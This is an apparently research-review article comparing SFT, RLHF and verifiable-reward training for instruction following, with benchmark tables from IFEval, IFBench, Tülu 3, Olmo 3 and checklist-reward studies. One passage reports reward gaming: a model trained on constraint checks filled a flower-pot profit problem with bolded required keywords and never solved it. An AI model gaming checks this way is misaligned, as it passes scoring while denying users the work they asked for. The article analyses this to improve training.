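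| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF only | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

Most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation appeared during reinforcement learning, and mixing in pretraining text reversed much of it. This remedy had little effect on labelers' preferences on the requests that OpenAI cared about. On DROP, SFT caused most of the loss, and the remedy barely helped. But the SFT model could probably still do the task. When Ouyang and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3. Without such examples, it seems to have stopped giving answers in the expected form.

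The strength of the KL penalty, which limits over-optimization, also affected answer quality. OpenAI's labelers rated answers highest at penalty weights of about 0.01 to 0.02. They rated answers poorly when there was no penalty and when it was 100 times the chosen value, a strength that kept the model too close to its starting point.

### Later comparisons of SFT and RLHF

Other developers soon adopted the method. Anthropic trained an assistant on human comparisons in 2022, reasoning that human feedback should help most where people can easily recognize a good answer but cannot write a rule for it. Meta used RLHF for Llama 2-Chat in 2023.

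*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports a direct human comparison between an SFT model and an RLHF model that the researchers trained with a modified form of PPO. On English helpfulness prompts, annotators preferred the RLHF model 44% of the time and the SFT model 30%. If the rest were ties, RLHF won 59% of the decided comparisons. On harmlessness prompts, annotators preferred the RLHF model by 62% to 5%. Combining the two sets of prompts would therefore have made RLHF look much better at following ordinary requests than it was.

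More recently, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reported that human evaluators preferred the model after reinforcement learning to the SFT model by 16 wins to 9 losses, or 64% without ties. Apple uses the term RLHF loosely for this stage, since a reward model trained on preference data scored general requests but fixed rules checked answers to mathematics and science problems. Apple says the reward-model prompts were the ones meant to improve instruction following and helpfulness, so human preferences probably account for most of the improvement, though the report does not separate the two signals.

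Apple's 64% and the 59% on English helpfulness prompts are both lower than the 73% that InstructGPT achieved over its SFT model. One likely reason is that SFT has improved. OpenAI used about 13,000 training prompts for SFT, whereas Apple combined human-written examples with a large amount of synthetic data filtered for quality. The studies also differ in their prompts, raters and treatment of ties, so the lower percentages do not establish that the benefit of preference training is shrinking.

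Apple found that the choice of prompts also mattered. Its graders disagreed on 20–30% of the preference data, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. The company selected prompts for which preferences were more consistent with ratings of overall helpfulness. Compared with its previous text prompts, the new set raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, by 7%. Human ratings of overall satisfaction rose by only 1.3–2.0%, so the automatic score alone would have exaggerated the benefit to users.

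### Does tuning only bring out what is already there?

The success of the 1.3B InstructGPT fits OpenAI's view that its training mostly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had. A model that small is unlikely to know more than one 135 times its size, so labelers probably preferred it because it attempted the right task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a broader version of this view, in which tuning of any kind teaches a model only a style of answering. If that is right, a small set of good examples, or even a good prompt, should be enough.

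*LIMA* (2023) is the paper most closely associated with the hypothesis. It used SFT on about 1,000 examples and no preference training. Human judges tended to prefer the resulting model to Alpaca 65B, which had 52 times as much training data. They generally preferred Claude and GPT-4 to LIMA, although LIMA won a fair number of comparisons. When the researchers tested LIMA on 20 prompts unlike its training examples, they rated 45% of its answers excellent, 35% acceptable and 20% failures.

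LIMA is good evidence that a small, carefully chosen SFT dataset can beat a large one. It is much weaker evidence about RLHF, because the experiment did not include a version of LIMA with preference training. Claude and GPT-4 had preference training, but their base models and other data also differed from LIMA's, so their lead over LIMA does not show how much preference training helps.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) goes further by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Its method, URIAL, places a general instruction and three fixed examples before every request. The researchers rewrote the example answers in a more appealing style because people often disliked the output that ordinary examples produced, even when it had no factual errors. They report that Llama 2 70B performed respectably with only one example.

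This seriously challenges the idea that a base model needs extensive training before it can act as an assistant. But URIAL's examples already reflect judgements about what people like, so the prompt supplies some of the information that preference training would otherwise provide. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-3 did too, because the team selected it using its reward model. Even with that help, GPT-3 lost 71% of its comparisons with InstructGPT. Newer base models probably respond better to such prompts, so this 2022 result may overstate today's gap.

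### Generalization to new requests

A better test of the hypothesis is to compare RLHF and SFT on requests unlike those in training. If both taught only a style of answering, there would be little reason to expect a difference. InstructGPT showed some early signs that its training carried over to new kinds of request. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French, although French was very rare in its training data. Asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote mostly in English but used the Swedish word for frog, "groda". OpenAI chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and showed no SFT answers beside them, so the examples are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

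Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) analysed the training stages separately in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They found that RLHF generalized better than SFT to inputs outside the training distribution but produced less diverse outputs. The difference in generalization is hard to explain if preference training merely teaches the model what it already learned from imitation.

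Part of the advantage may come from the data rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Once a reward model exists, a developer can train on new prompts without paying people to write answers. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts, more than twice as many as its SFT stage. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this explanation with experiments on decision-making tasks. In those experiments, SFT models seemed to memorize mainly because every training example used the same instructions. When the instructions varied and the example answers included worked reasoning, SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning.

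*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its simplified model, a problem has $K$ possible answers, each representing a method of solving it. If a new test relies only on methods that each made up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers, the error of SFT is provably at most on the order of $K^{-3}$, so SFT generalizes to methods that its examples cover well. Because the shares add up to 1, at most $\log K$ methods can meet this condition, which is only 6 out of 1,000 with natural logarithms. Reinforcement learning does better on the remaining methods in this model because it explores and learns a more balanced distribution of answers.

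Neither of these studies concerns human preferences, so they cannot overturn Kirk and colleagues' finding, but they do weaken any general claim that SFT only memorizes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, noted that researchers lacked a comprehensive comparison of how RLHF and SFT change with scale. The evidence is compatible with a modest version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which a base model needs little data to start acting as an assistant, but it fits poorly with the claim that the tuning method makes no further difference.

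### The cost in diversity

The loss of diversity follows fairly directly from the objective. SFT fits the whole spread of example answers, so if half the examples take one approach and half take another, the model should learn to use both. RLHF seeks a high average score, and only the KL penalty discourages it from always giving the highest-scoring answer. Without the pretraining term, the ideal solution to that trade-off is

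$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally probable under the SFT model and one scores 0.1 higher, the reward model predicts that labelers would choose the higher-scoring one only 52.5% of the time. But with InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the ideal RLHF model would be $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as likely to produce that answer as the other. Real training stops well short of this ideal but shifts probabilities in the same direction, so a slight preference among labelers can become a near-certainty in the model's output.

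The same pressure exists when a program supplies the reward. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), SFT and reinforcement learning with checked answers both reduced the variety of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's final answers, but reinforcement learning reduced it much more. Reinforcement learning also left more competition problems unsolved after repeated attempts. SFT made the model's next-token choices more varied, even though its final answers became less varied. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

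Win rates based on single answers cannot detect this loss of variety. A labeler who sees one story about a frog cannot tell that the model would write nearly the same story for anyone who asked. The loss matters more for writing and brainstorming, which made up more than half of InstructGPT's prompts, than for factual questions. Restoring variety can reduce the gains from preference training. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work that replaced the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the starting model, which made outputs more diverse but less aligned with people's preferences.

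## Constraints that a program can check

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3. That result depends on how labelers read the limits customers wrote, and few people will count words to check a 400-word limit. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks that use code to check whether an answer meets each constraint. Developers can also use the code as a training reward, which lets them compare preference training with program checks on the same behaviour.

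### Two benchmarks

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the benchmark IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 25 constraint templates. Some set a minimum number of words or an exact number of bullet points. Others require or forbid certain keywords, ban commas, or require an answer entirely in lower case or in JSON, a data format. Each of the 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with one or more of these constraints. Random combinations can conflict (five paragraphs in under 20 words, for example), so the team used a language model to remove illogical prompts and reword the rest, then checked and edited them by hand. They left out requests such as "write with a funny tone", which have no clear standard. Developers now tend to score such requests with rubrics or checklists.

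IFEval has two scores. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints met, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint. If failures were independent, a model that meets each constraint 90% of the time would fully meet a prompt with three constraints about 73% of the time. In late 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints and fully met 76.9% of the prompts.

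By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint templates. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new templates and 300 prompts. Most of the prompts combine a constraint with a previously unpublished request from a real user. The new constraints include keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, using only words with a prime number of letters, and copying a given span of the prompt. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

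Many of IFBench's constraints are harder than IFEval's, so low scores on IFBench do not prove that models had overfitted to IFEval. Writing a paragraph using only words of prime length, for example, is harder than avoiding commas. Pyatkin and colleagues found better evidence of overfitting when they trained a model on IFEval's templates with different numbers. The model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, then tested on limits of 1 to 20. It scored consistently lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range or a wider one. Part of what it had learned about each constraint applied only to the numbers used in training.

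### How a check works

One IFBench constraint is that no two consecutive words may share the same first letter. A program can check this in four steps:

1. Split the answer into words at the spaces.
2. Remove punctuation and formatting marks from each word and put it in lower case.
3. Compare the first letter of each word with the first letter of the next.
4. Return "not followed" at the first match, or "followed" if there is none.

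"Lemons make good tarts" passes, while "Lemons make marvellous tarts" fails at the third word. Without the second step, two neighbouring words in italics would always fail, because both begin with an asterisk in markdown. The one-word answer "No" passes whatever the question was, because it has no neighbouring word to compare it with.

Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which can be unfair. If the prompt asks for an email ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a simple text comparison fails because of the asterisks. Loose scoring therefore also checks the answer with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination. This gives eight versions, including the original, and the model gets credit if any of them passes, so a loose score can never be lower than the strict one.

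Loose scoring also passes some answers that break the constraint. A 103-word answer that opens with "Sure, here it is:" on its own line would pass a 100-word limit, because the version without that line has 99 words. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. The choice made little difference for GPT-4, whose prompt-level accuracy was 76.9% under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

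### What each training stage contributed

Scores for each stage of training are available for two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. The Tülu 3 8B scores come from Pyatkin and colleagues. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores for the Olmo 3 "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before answering. AlpacaEval measures how often an LLM judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, with a correction for length. The evaluation settings differ between the two families, so the scores in the table are best compared within each model.

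| Model and stage | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final (RLVR) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, SFT | 77.9 | 30.0 | 43.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, DPO | 75.9 | 28.3 | 50.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, final (RL) | 88.2 | 41.6 | 52.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, SFT | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
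| Olmo 3 Think 32B, final (RL) | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, longer RL | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

In Tülu 3, preference training with DPO cut the SFT model's failures by nearly a third on IFEval but by only about 6% on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints. The AlpacaEval score nearly tripled over the same stage. LLM judges supplied the preferences, so this is AI feedback rather than human feedback. Some of the gain may also come from the prompts, because Tülu 3's developers generated synthetic data aimed at following constraints.

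In Olmo 3, constraint scores fell after DPO at both sizes and on both benchmarks. The drops of 2.0 and 3.3 points on IFEval are probably real, since repeated runs of that test typically varied by about 0.9 points. But for each prompt in the preference data, the developers used an answer from Qwen 3 32B as the preferred one and an answer from the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected one, without anyone comparing the two. They did this to improve reasoning, and it raised scores in mathematics and coding.

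These pairs carry less information about constraints than about mathematics. Qwen 3 32B scores 87.4 on IFEval and the 0.6B model scores 62.3. If their failures were independent, then in about 33% of pairs on such prompts only the preferred answer would meet the constraints, and in 8% only the rejected answer would. In the other 59%, both answers would meet the constraints or both would fail. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the models score 80.3 and 11.2, so in about 71% of pairs only the preferred answer would be correct, and in 2% only the rejected answer would be.

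The loss more likely occurred because SFT had already set a high standard, since a weak signal would explain a small gain but not a loss. For the SFT stage, Olmo 3's developers kept only those answers to constraint prompts that passed the programs' checks, but they didn't filter the preferred answers in the DPO pairs this way. When they fine-tuned a development model directly on those preferred answers, its IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 76.0, about as much as with DPO (75.2).

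Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach a model to follow constraints fairly well when the training examples contain them. In one of Olmo 3's data experiments, a model fine-tuned on 100,000 reasoning examples scored 35.7 on IFEval. Adding up to 100,000 examples with explicit constraints raised the score to 70.4. How much preference training improves on SFT therefore depends heavily on what the SFT data already covered.

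The largest gains in Olmo 3 came from the last stage, where programs checked answers to constraint, mathematics and coding prompts and an LLM judge scored general chat. Training the 32B model for longer raised its IFBench score by another 20 points. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a similar gain for a model from outside the institute. Its IFEval score rose from 66.4 at the final SFT checkpoint to 82.8 after 40 steps of reinforcement learning, and its IFBench score rose from 21.7 to 44.3. On a Hindi version of IFEval, however, its score fell from 52.7 to 50.6. That drop is small enough to be noise, but a 16-point gain in English with no gain in Hindi suggests that IFEval doesn't measure instruction following in general.

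### Scores of leading models

In May 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published IFBench scores measured by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku all scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. This order does not match the models' general ability, since Claude Opus 4.7 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis attributed the mismatch to developers' heavy investment in coding and tool use, where progress, in his view, rarely improves constraint following.

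Ai2's article said that models had not saturated IFBench. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index "due to saturation", because it no longer separated leading models well enough. The top three scores on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page are almost level, at 83.3% for Grok 4.3 and 82.9% for both Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3. But other strong models scored more than 20 points lower in May, so the benchmark could still show which developers had not made constraints a priority.

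### Using the checks as the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues applied RLVR to constraints and called their version IF-RLVR. It needs only prompts with constraints and a checking function for each constraint.

The team built the prompts by taking ordinary requests from Tülu 3's SFT data and adding up to five or six constraints to each. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 templates and from 29 new training templates called IFTrain. The team used a table of conflicting constraints to avoid impossible combinations. The numbers in the templates covered a wider range than those in the tests. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

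For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the result of check $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that set how much that constraint counts. If every constraint counts for 1, an answer that meets two out of three earns 2.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a variant of PPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in most of these runs), and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers earn rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, the average is 2, so training makes the first answer more probable, makes the last less probable and leaves the middle two alone. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

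Olmo 3's developers gave an answer 1 point if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise. Suppose a prompt has five independent constraints and the model meets each one half the time. On average, one answer in 32 meets all five, so a group of 16 answers contains at least one such answer only about 40% of the time. The other 60% of groups would give no training signal, because every answer would score 0. Partial credit, which adds up points for each constraint met, would nearly always separate better answers from worse ones, but it also rewards answers that ignore a difficult constraint and meet the easy ones.

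IF-RLVR raised the scores of the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than stopping at three, although IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.

Probably only part of the IFBench gain is generalization to new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues describe IFTrain and IFBench as separate, but their published lists share one template almost word for word, in which a keyword must be a particular word of a particular sentence. Other templates are similar. The response must include one palindrome in IFTrain and at least ten in IFBench, and repeated words are forbidden in IFTrain and limited in number in IFBench. Most of these close matches are in IFBench's "words" category, which had the largest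 gain, from 7.0 to 48.1. But the score for formatting constraints, which have fewer close matches, also rose, from 35.2 to 64.3, so the model seems to have learned something more general.

Training on single requests did not fully prepare models for conversations in which the user sees an answer and then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 34.7 on the ordinary IFBench test after training only on such rewrites, compared with 45.9 after training on single requests and 54.8 after training on a mixture of both.

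### Preference pairs against direct rewards

IF-RLVR differs from ordinary preference training in both the signal and the algorithm. To separate their effects, Pyatkin and colleagues used the same checking functions to build preference pairs. Five models answered each prompt, and each pair contained a preferred answer that met every constraint and a rejected answer that failed at least one. They then trained with either DPO on these pairs or GRPO on the same 31,751 prompts.

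| Starting model (Tülu 3 8B) | Test | Before | After DPO on checked pairs | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| SFT | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| SFT and DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| SFT and DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored higher in every comparison, with a large lead of 9 to 10 points on IFEval. On IFBench it led by only 3.4 points when training started from the SFT model and 1.3 when training started from the DPO model. With 300 prompts, each IFBench score has a sampling error of about 2.6 points, so these results are weak evidence that GRPO-trained models follow unfamiliar constraints better.

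Programs chose the preferred answers, so the experiment compares two ways of using the same checks rather than human taste with program checks. The prompts were also identical, so GRPO probably did better because it corrects the model's own answers, while DPO learned from answers that other models had written. The five models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts, and even the best of them, Qwen 72B, met every constraint only 26% of the time. Of the prompts that models answered fully correctly, 54% had a single constraint and 2% had five. Because the dataset was built from these successes, GRPO also trained on easy prompts, which may be why it scored 30.6 on IFBench here and 44.6 in the main run.

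Human comparisons would probably give a weaker signal than these pairs. A model can learn a constraint from a choice between two answers only if one answer meets it, the other doesn't, and the labeler notices and cares. When two answers each have an 80% chance of meeting a word limit, they differ on it only 32% of the time. Even when they differ, the labeler may care more about a clearer explanation than about ten extra words.

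### Training without any preferences

Pyatkin and colleagues also applied IF-RLVR directly to base models, with no SFT or preference training. They could not score these models beforehand because base models have no chat format. The table gives scores after training, with IFEval first and IFBench second.

| Base model | Trained directly from the base | Trained from a tuned version |
|---|---|---|
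| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2 / 54.1 | 92.2 / 44.6 (Tülu 3, DPO) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.8 / 53.7 | 89.1 / 45.9 (Qwen Instruct) |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 / 46.6 | 74.5 / 44.6 (OLMo 2 Instruct) |

Program checks alone were therefore enough to reach high scores. Models trained from the base scored 2 to 10 points higher on IFBench than those that had already had preference training. But they were also prompted to reason before answering, with up to 10,240 tokens to do so, and were trained without a KL penalty, so the result doesn't show that preference training harms generalization. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the better generalization to reasoning, which lets a model plan a sentence in advance when, for example, every word must have a prime number of letters.

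High constraint scores did not make these models useful assistants. The Qwen model trained from the base scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the DPO version of Tülu 3 scored 84.3. Yet the Qwen model scored 53.7 on IFBench, close to the 54.3–58.6% that Artificial Analysis later measured for Claude models. The two groups ran the test separately, so the comparison is rough, but it supports Jackson's view that the benchmark measures a narrow skill that improves mainly when developers train for it.

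The starting point matters for some results. In the experiment on identical prompts, GRPO reached 89.7 on IFEval when it followed DPO and 85.8 when it directly followed SFT. Olmo 3's developers made the same comparison with their 7B model and found no such benefit for constraints. In single runs, the model scored 82.3 with the DPO stage and 82.8 without it. However, including DPO raised the average across all their tests from 71.9 to 74.1.

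### When constraints displace the task

IF-RLVR mainly harmed the quality that preference training had improved most. It lowered the Tülu model's AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3, which is below the model's score before the final stage of normal training but above the SFT model's 12.4. Knowledge and mathematics scores fell by only one or two points.

To examine the trade-off, Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate answers from 1 to 10, showing it the task but not the constraint. The model's answers scored higher before IF-RLVR than after. Some of this drop is unavoidable. A one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will read badly to a judge that hasn't been shown the rule, however skilfully the model wrote it. The experiment does not show how much of the drop is unavoidable and how much comes from the model neglecting the task.

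In one of the published outputs, the model plainly neglected the question. The task was to find the price cut that would maximize profit for a shop that sells 20 pots of flowers a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price. The response also had to include at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and at least six highlighted passages. The model kept repeating the required words in bold and did no calculation.

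The problem takes two lines of algebra. If the cut is $x$ yuan, the profit is $(40-x)(20+25x)$, which is highest at $x = 19.6$ and comes to 10,404 yuan. But the reward did not depend on that answer, and repeating bold keywords is an efficient way to meet all the conditions. This over-optimization happened because the reward left out most of what the user wanted. The programs scored the text correctly, whereas in RLHF a reward model can misjudge unusual text. The prompt made matters worse by asking for 972 words, far more than this problem needs.

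### Adding a preference score

Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy was to bring a reward model back in. For an answer with constraint reward $V$ and preference score $S$, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \alpha \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\alpha$ was 7, roughly the reward model's average score on a large set of answers. The reward model came from Tülu 3 and, like Tülu 3's DPO stage, relied on AI preferences.

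Suppose the flower problem came with two constraints worth 1 point each, and the model wrote four answers. The preference scores below are made up for illustration.

| Answer | $V$ | $S$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem and meets both constraints | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Solves the problem and meets one constraint | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Repeats keywords and meets both constraints | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Solves the problem and meets neither constraint | 0 | 9 | 0 |

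With the checks alone, the average reward is 1.25, so the keyword list is 0.75 above average and training makes it more probable. With the combined reward, the average is 1.625 and the keyword list falls slightly below it. A real solution that misses one constraint now gets a higher reward than the keyword list. A good answer that ignores both constraints still gets nothing, so the model can't get reward by scoring well on the reward model alone. The threshold also means that raising $S$ from 9 to 20 brings no extra reward, so training does little to encourage exploiting the reward model's errors.

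After 1,100 steps, the model trained this way had most of its chat quality back:

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO version, before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint checks and preference score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward recovered 84% of the loss on AlpacaEval but kept only 45% of the gain on IFEval and 24% of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues understate this difference when they describe the combined model as slightly worse at following instructions than the one trained on checks alone. The preference score may not be responsible for the whole difference, because the combined run also used half as many answers per prompt as the standard setup. The experiment is convincing evidence that each signal limits the other's excesses, but it does not establish how good the best compromise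 could be. The team reported only one threshold and one pair of bonuses, and a reward model trained on people's choices might produce a different balance.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues instead scored answers to constraint prompts only with the programs, and used an LLM judge to score answers to separate chat prompts from 0 to 1. A list of keywords could therefore still earn full marks on a constraint prompt. When they extended the 32B model's training from 750 to 2,300 steps, IFBench rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and AlpacaEval fell from 74.2 to 69.1, the same score as after SFT. The run also included mathematics and coding rewards, so the constraints may not have caused the decline. But a decline is what one would expect if a preference signal protects the quality of an answer only when it scores the same answers that the programs check.

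## Instructions that take judgement to check

A program can check an answer's word count, but not whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old or whether a chatbot has followed its operator's rules throughout a conversation. A reward model can respond to such requirements, but it returns one overall score, so an answer that ignores one of them can still get the highest score if it is better in other ways. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly split each instruction into a list of separate requirements, called a checklist or rubric, and had a language model judge whether the answer meets each one.

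### From an instruction to a reward

Suppose a user writes, "Explain to a ten-year-old how a vaccine works, in under 80 words, with a comparison from everyday life." Training on this request takes four steps:

1. A person or a language model turns the request into yes-or-no questions. Would a ten-year-old understand the answer? Is it correct? Does it contain an everyday comparison? Is it under 80 words?
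2. A judge model reads the request and the answer and marks each question. A program can handle the word count.
3. A formula combines the marks into one number.
4. An algorithm such as GRPO compares that number across several answers to the same request, or the developer makes a DPO pair from a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer.

If $s_i$ is 1 when the answer meets item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the item's weight, a common formula is

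$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights, this is the share of items met. A stricter rule gives 1 if the answer meets every item and 0 otherwise. The table applies both rules to three answers, with made-up preference scores for comparison.

| Answer | Suits a ten-year-old | Correct | Comparison | Under 80 words | Share met | All-or-nothing | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
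| Lively, 110 words | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.75 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Plain, 75 words | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Textbook style, 60 words | no | yes | no | yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

The preference scores average 1.6, and GRPO would reinforce the lively answer most, even though it breaks the word limit. If the reward is instead the share of items met, the average is 0.75. Only the plain answer scores above that. The lively answer scores exactly the average, so GRPO would neither reinforce nor discourage it.

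The model still receives only one number per answer. A fourth answer that got vaccines wrong but met the other three requirements would earn 0.75, the same as the lively one. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls this reward ambiguity, in contrast to the sparse rewards of the all-or-nothing rule. Weights help. If the first two requirements count double, the lively answer earns 0.83 and the incorrect one 0.67.

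### Checklists and reward models compared

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, built checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. Small Qwen 2.5 models first wrote answers of varying quality to each request. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways such answers could fail as checklist items and weighted each item from 0 to 100. The same model scored pairs of answers from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on every item. Where a program could check an item, the program's result counted for half the item's score. The team kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on any single item and trained the 7B model on them with DPO.

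The comparison runs repeated the training with pairs chosen by two reward models, and with pairs chosen by the same 72B judge giving one overall score. InFoBench and FollowBench test open-ended constraints, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general chat.

| How the pairs were chosen | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
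| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge and programs, with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The last two rows are the most informative, because they use the same judge model. Training with one overall score lowered all five results (Arena-Hard only slightly), while training with a checklist raised all five. The paper's title is too strong, though, because the Skywork reward model did better on both tests of general chat, by more than 4 points on AlpacaEval. Checklists also did not make SFT unnecessary. From the base model, SFT reached 55.8 on FollowBench, while checklist training reached only 51.7.

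An overall score can fail to distinguish a good answer from a bad one. In one published example, a judge scored two attempts to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, one correct and the other a jumble of several languages. It gave both 100 out of 100 when it scored each as a whole, but 95.2 and 0 when it went through the checklist. The Skywork model made the opposite error in another example. It scored two acceptable sentences containing the word "dense" at 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them almost equally.

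Even so, the reward models were better at predicting which answer people preferred. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, a test of that ability, Skywork was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the checklist scores. A signal can therefore predict overall preference well and still work poorly for training a model to follow constraints.

### Combining a judge with programs

Language models are poor at counting, so it makes sense to check word limits with code. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in reinforcement learning. Programs checked length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged everything else, such as style and content. Each part gave an answer 1 if it met all the constraints that part checked and 0 if not. The reward was the average of these two scores and used no human preferences. The training data contained about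 22,000 English requests, each a single message with about six constraints.

The team started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and compared the result with the finished Tülu 3, which had gone through DPO and RLVR. Multi-IF tests models on conversations in several languages, and the table gives its score for the third turn. SysBench tests whether a model follows its system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation to set the chatbot's rules. IFEval is scored strictly, by prompt.

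| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | Multi-IF | SysBench | CFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.4 | 40.3 | 33.2 | 63.0 | 7.9 |
| SFT, then VerIF | 84.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 72.0 | 22.0 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | 79.7 | 51.2 | 48.9 | 72.0 | 39.9 |

The gains on Multi-IF and SysBench are the most interesting because the training data contained no conversations or system prompts. The model seems to have learned to attend to stated requirements wherever they appear. But the finished Tülu 3 still scored much higher on AlpacaEval, so this reward was not a substitute for preference training in general chat.

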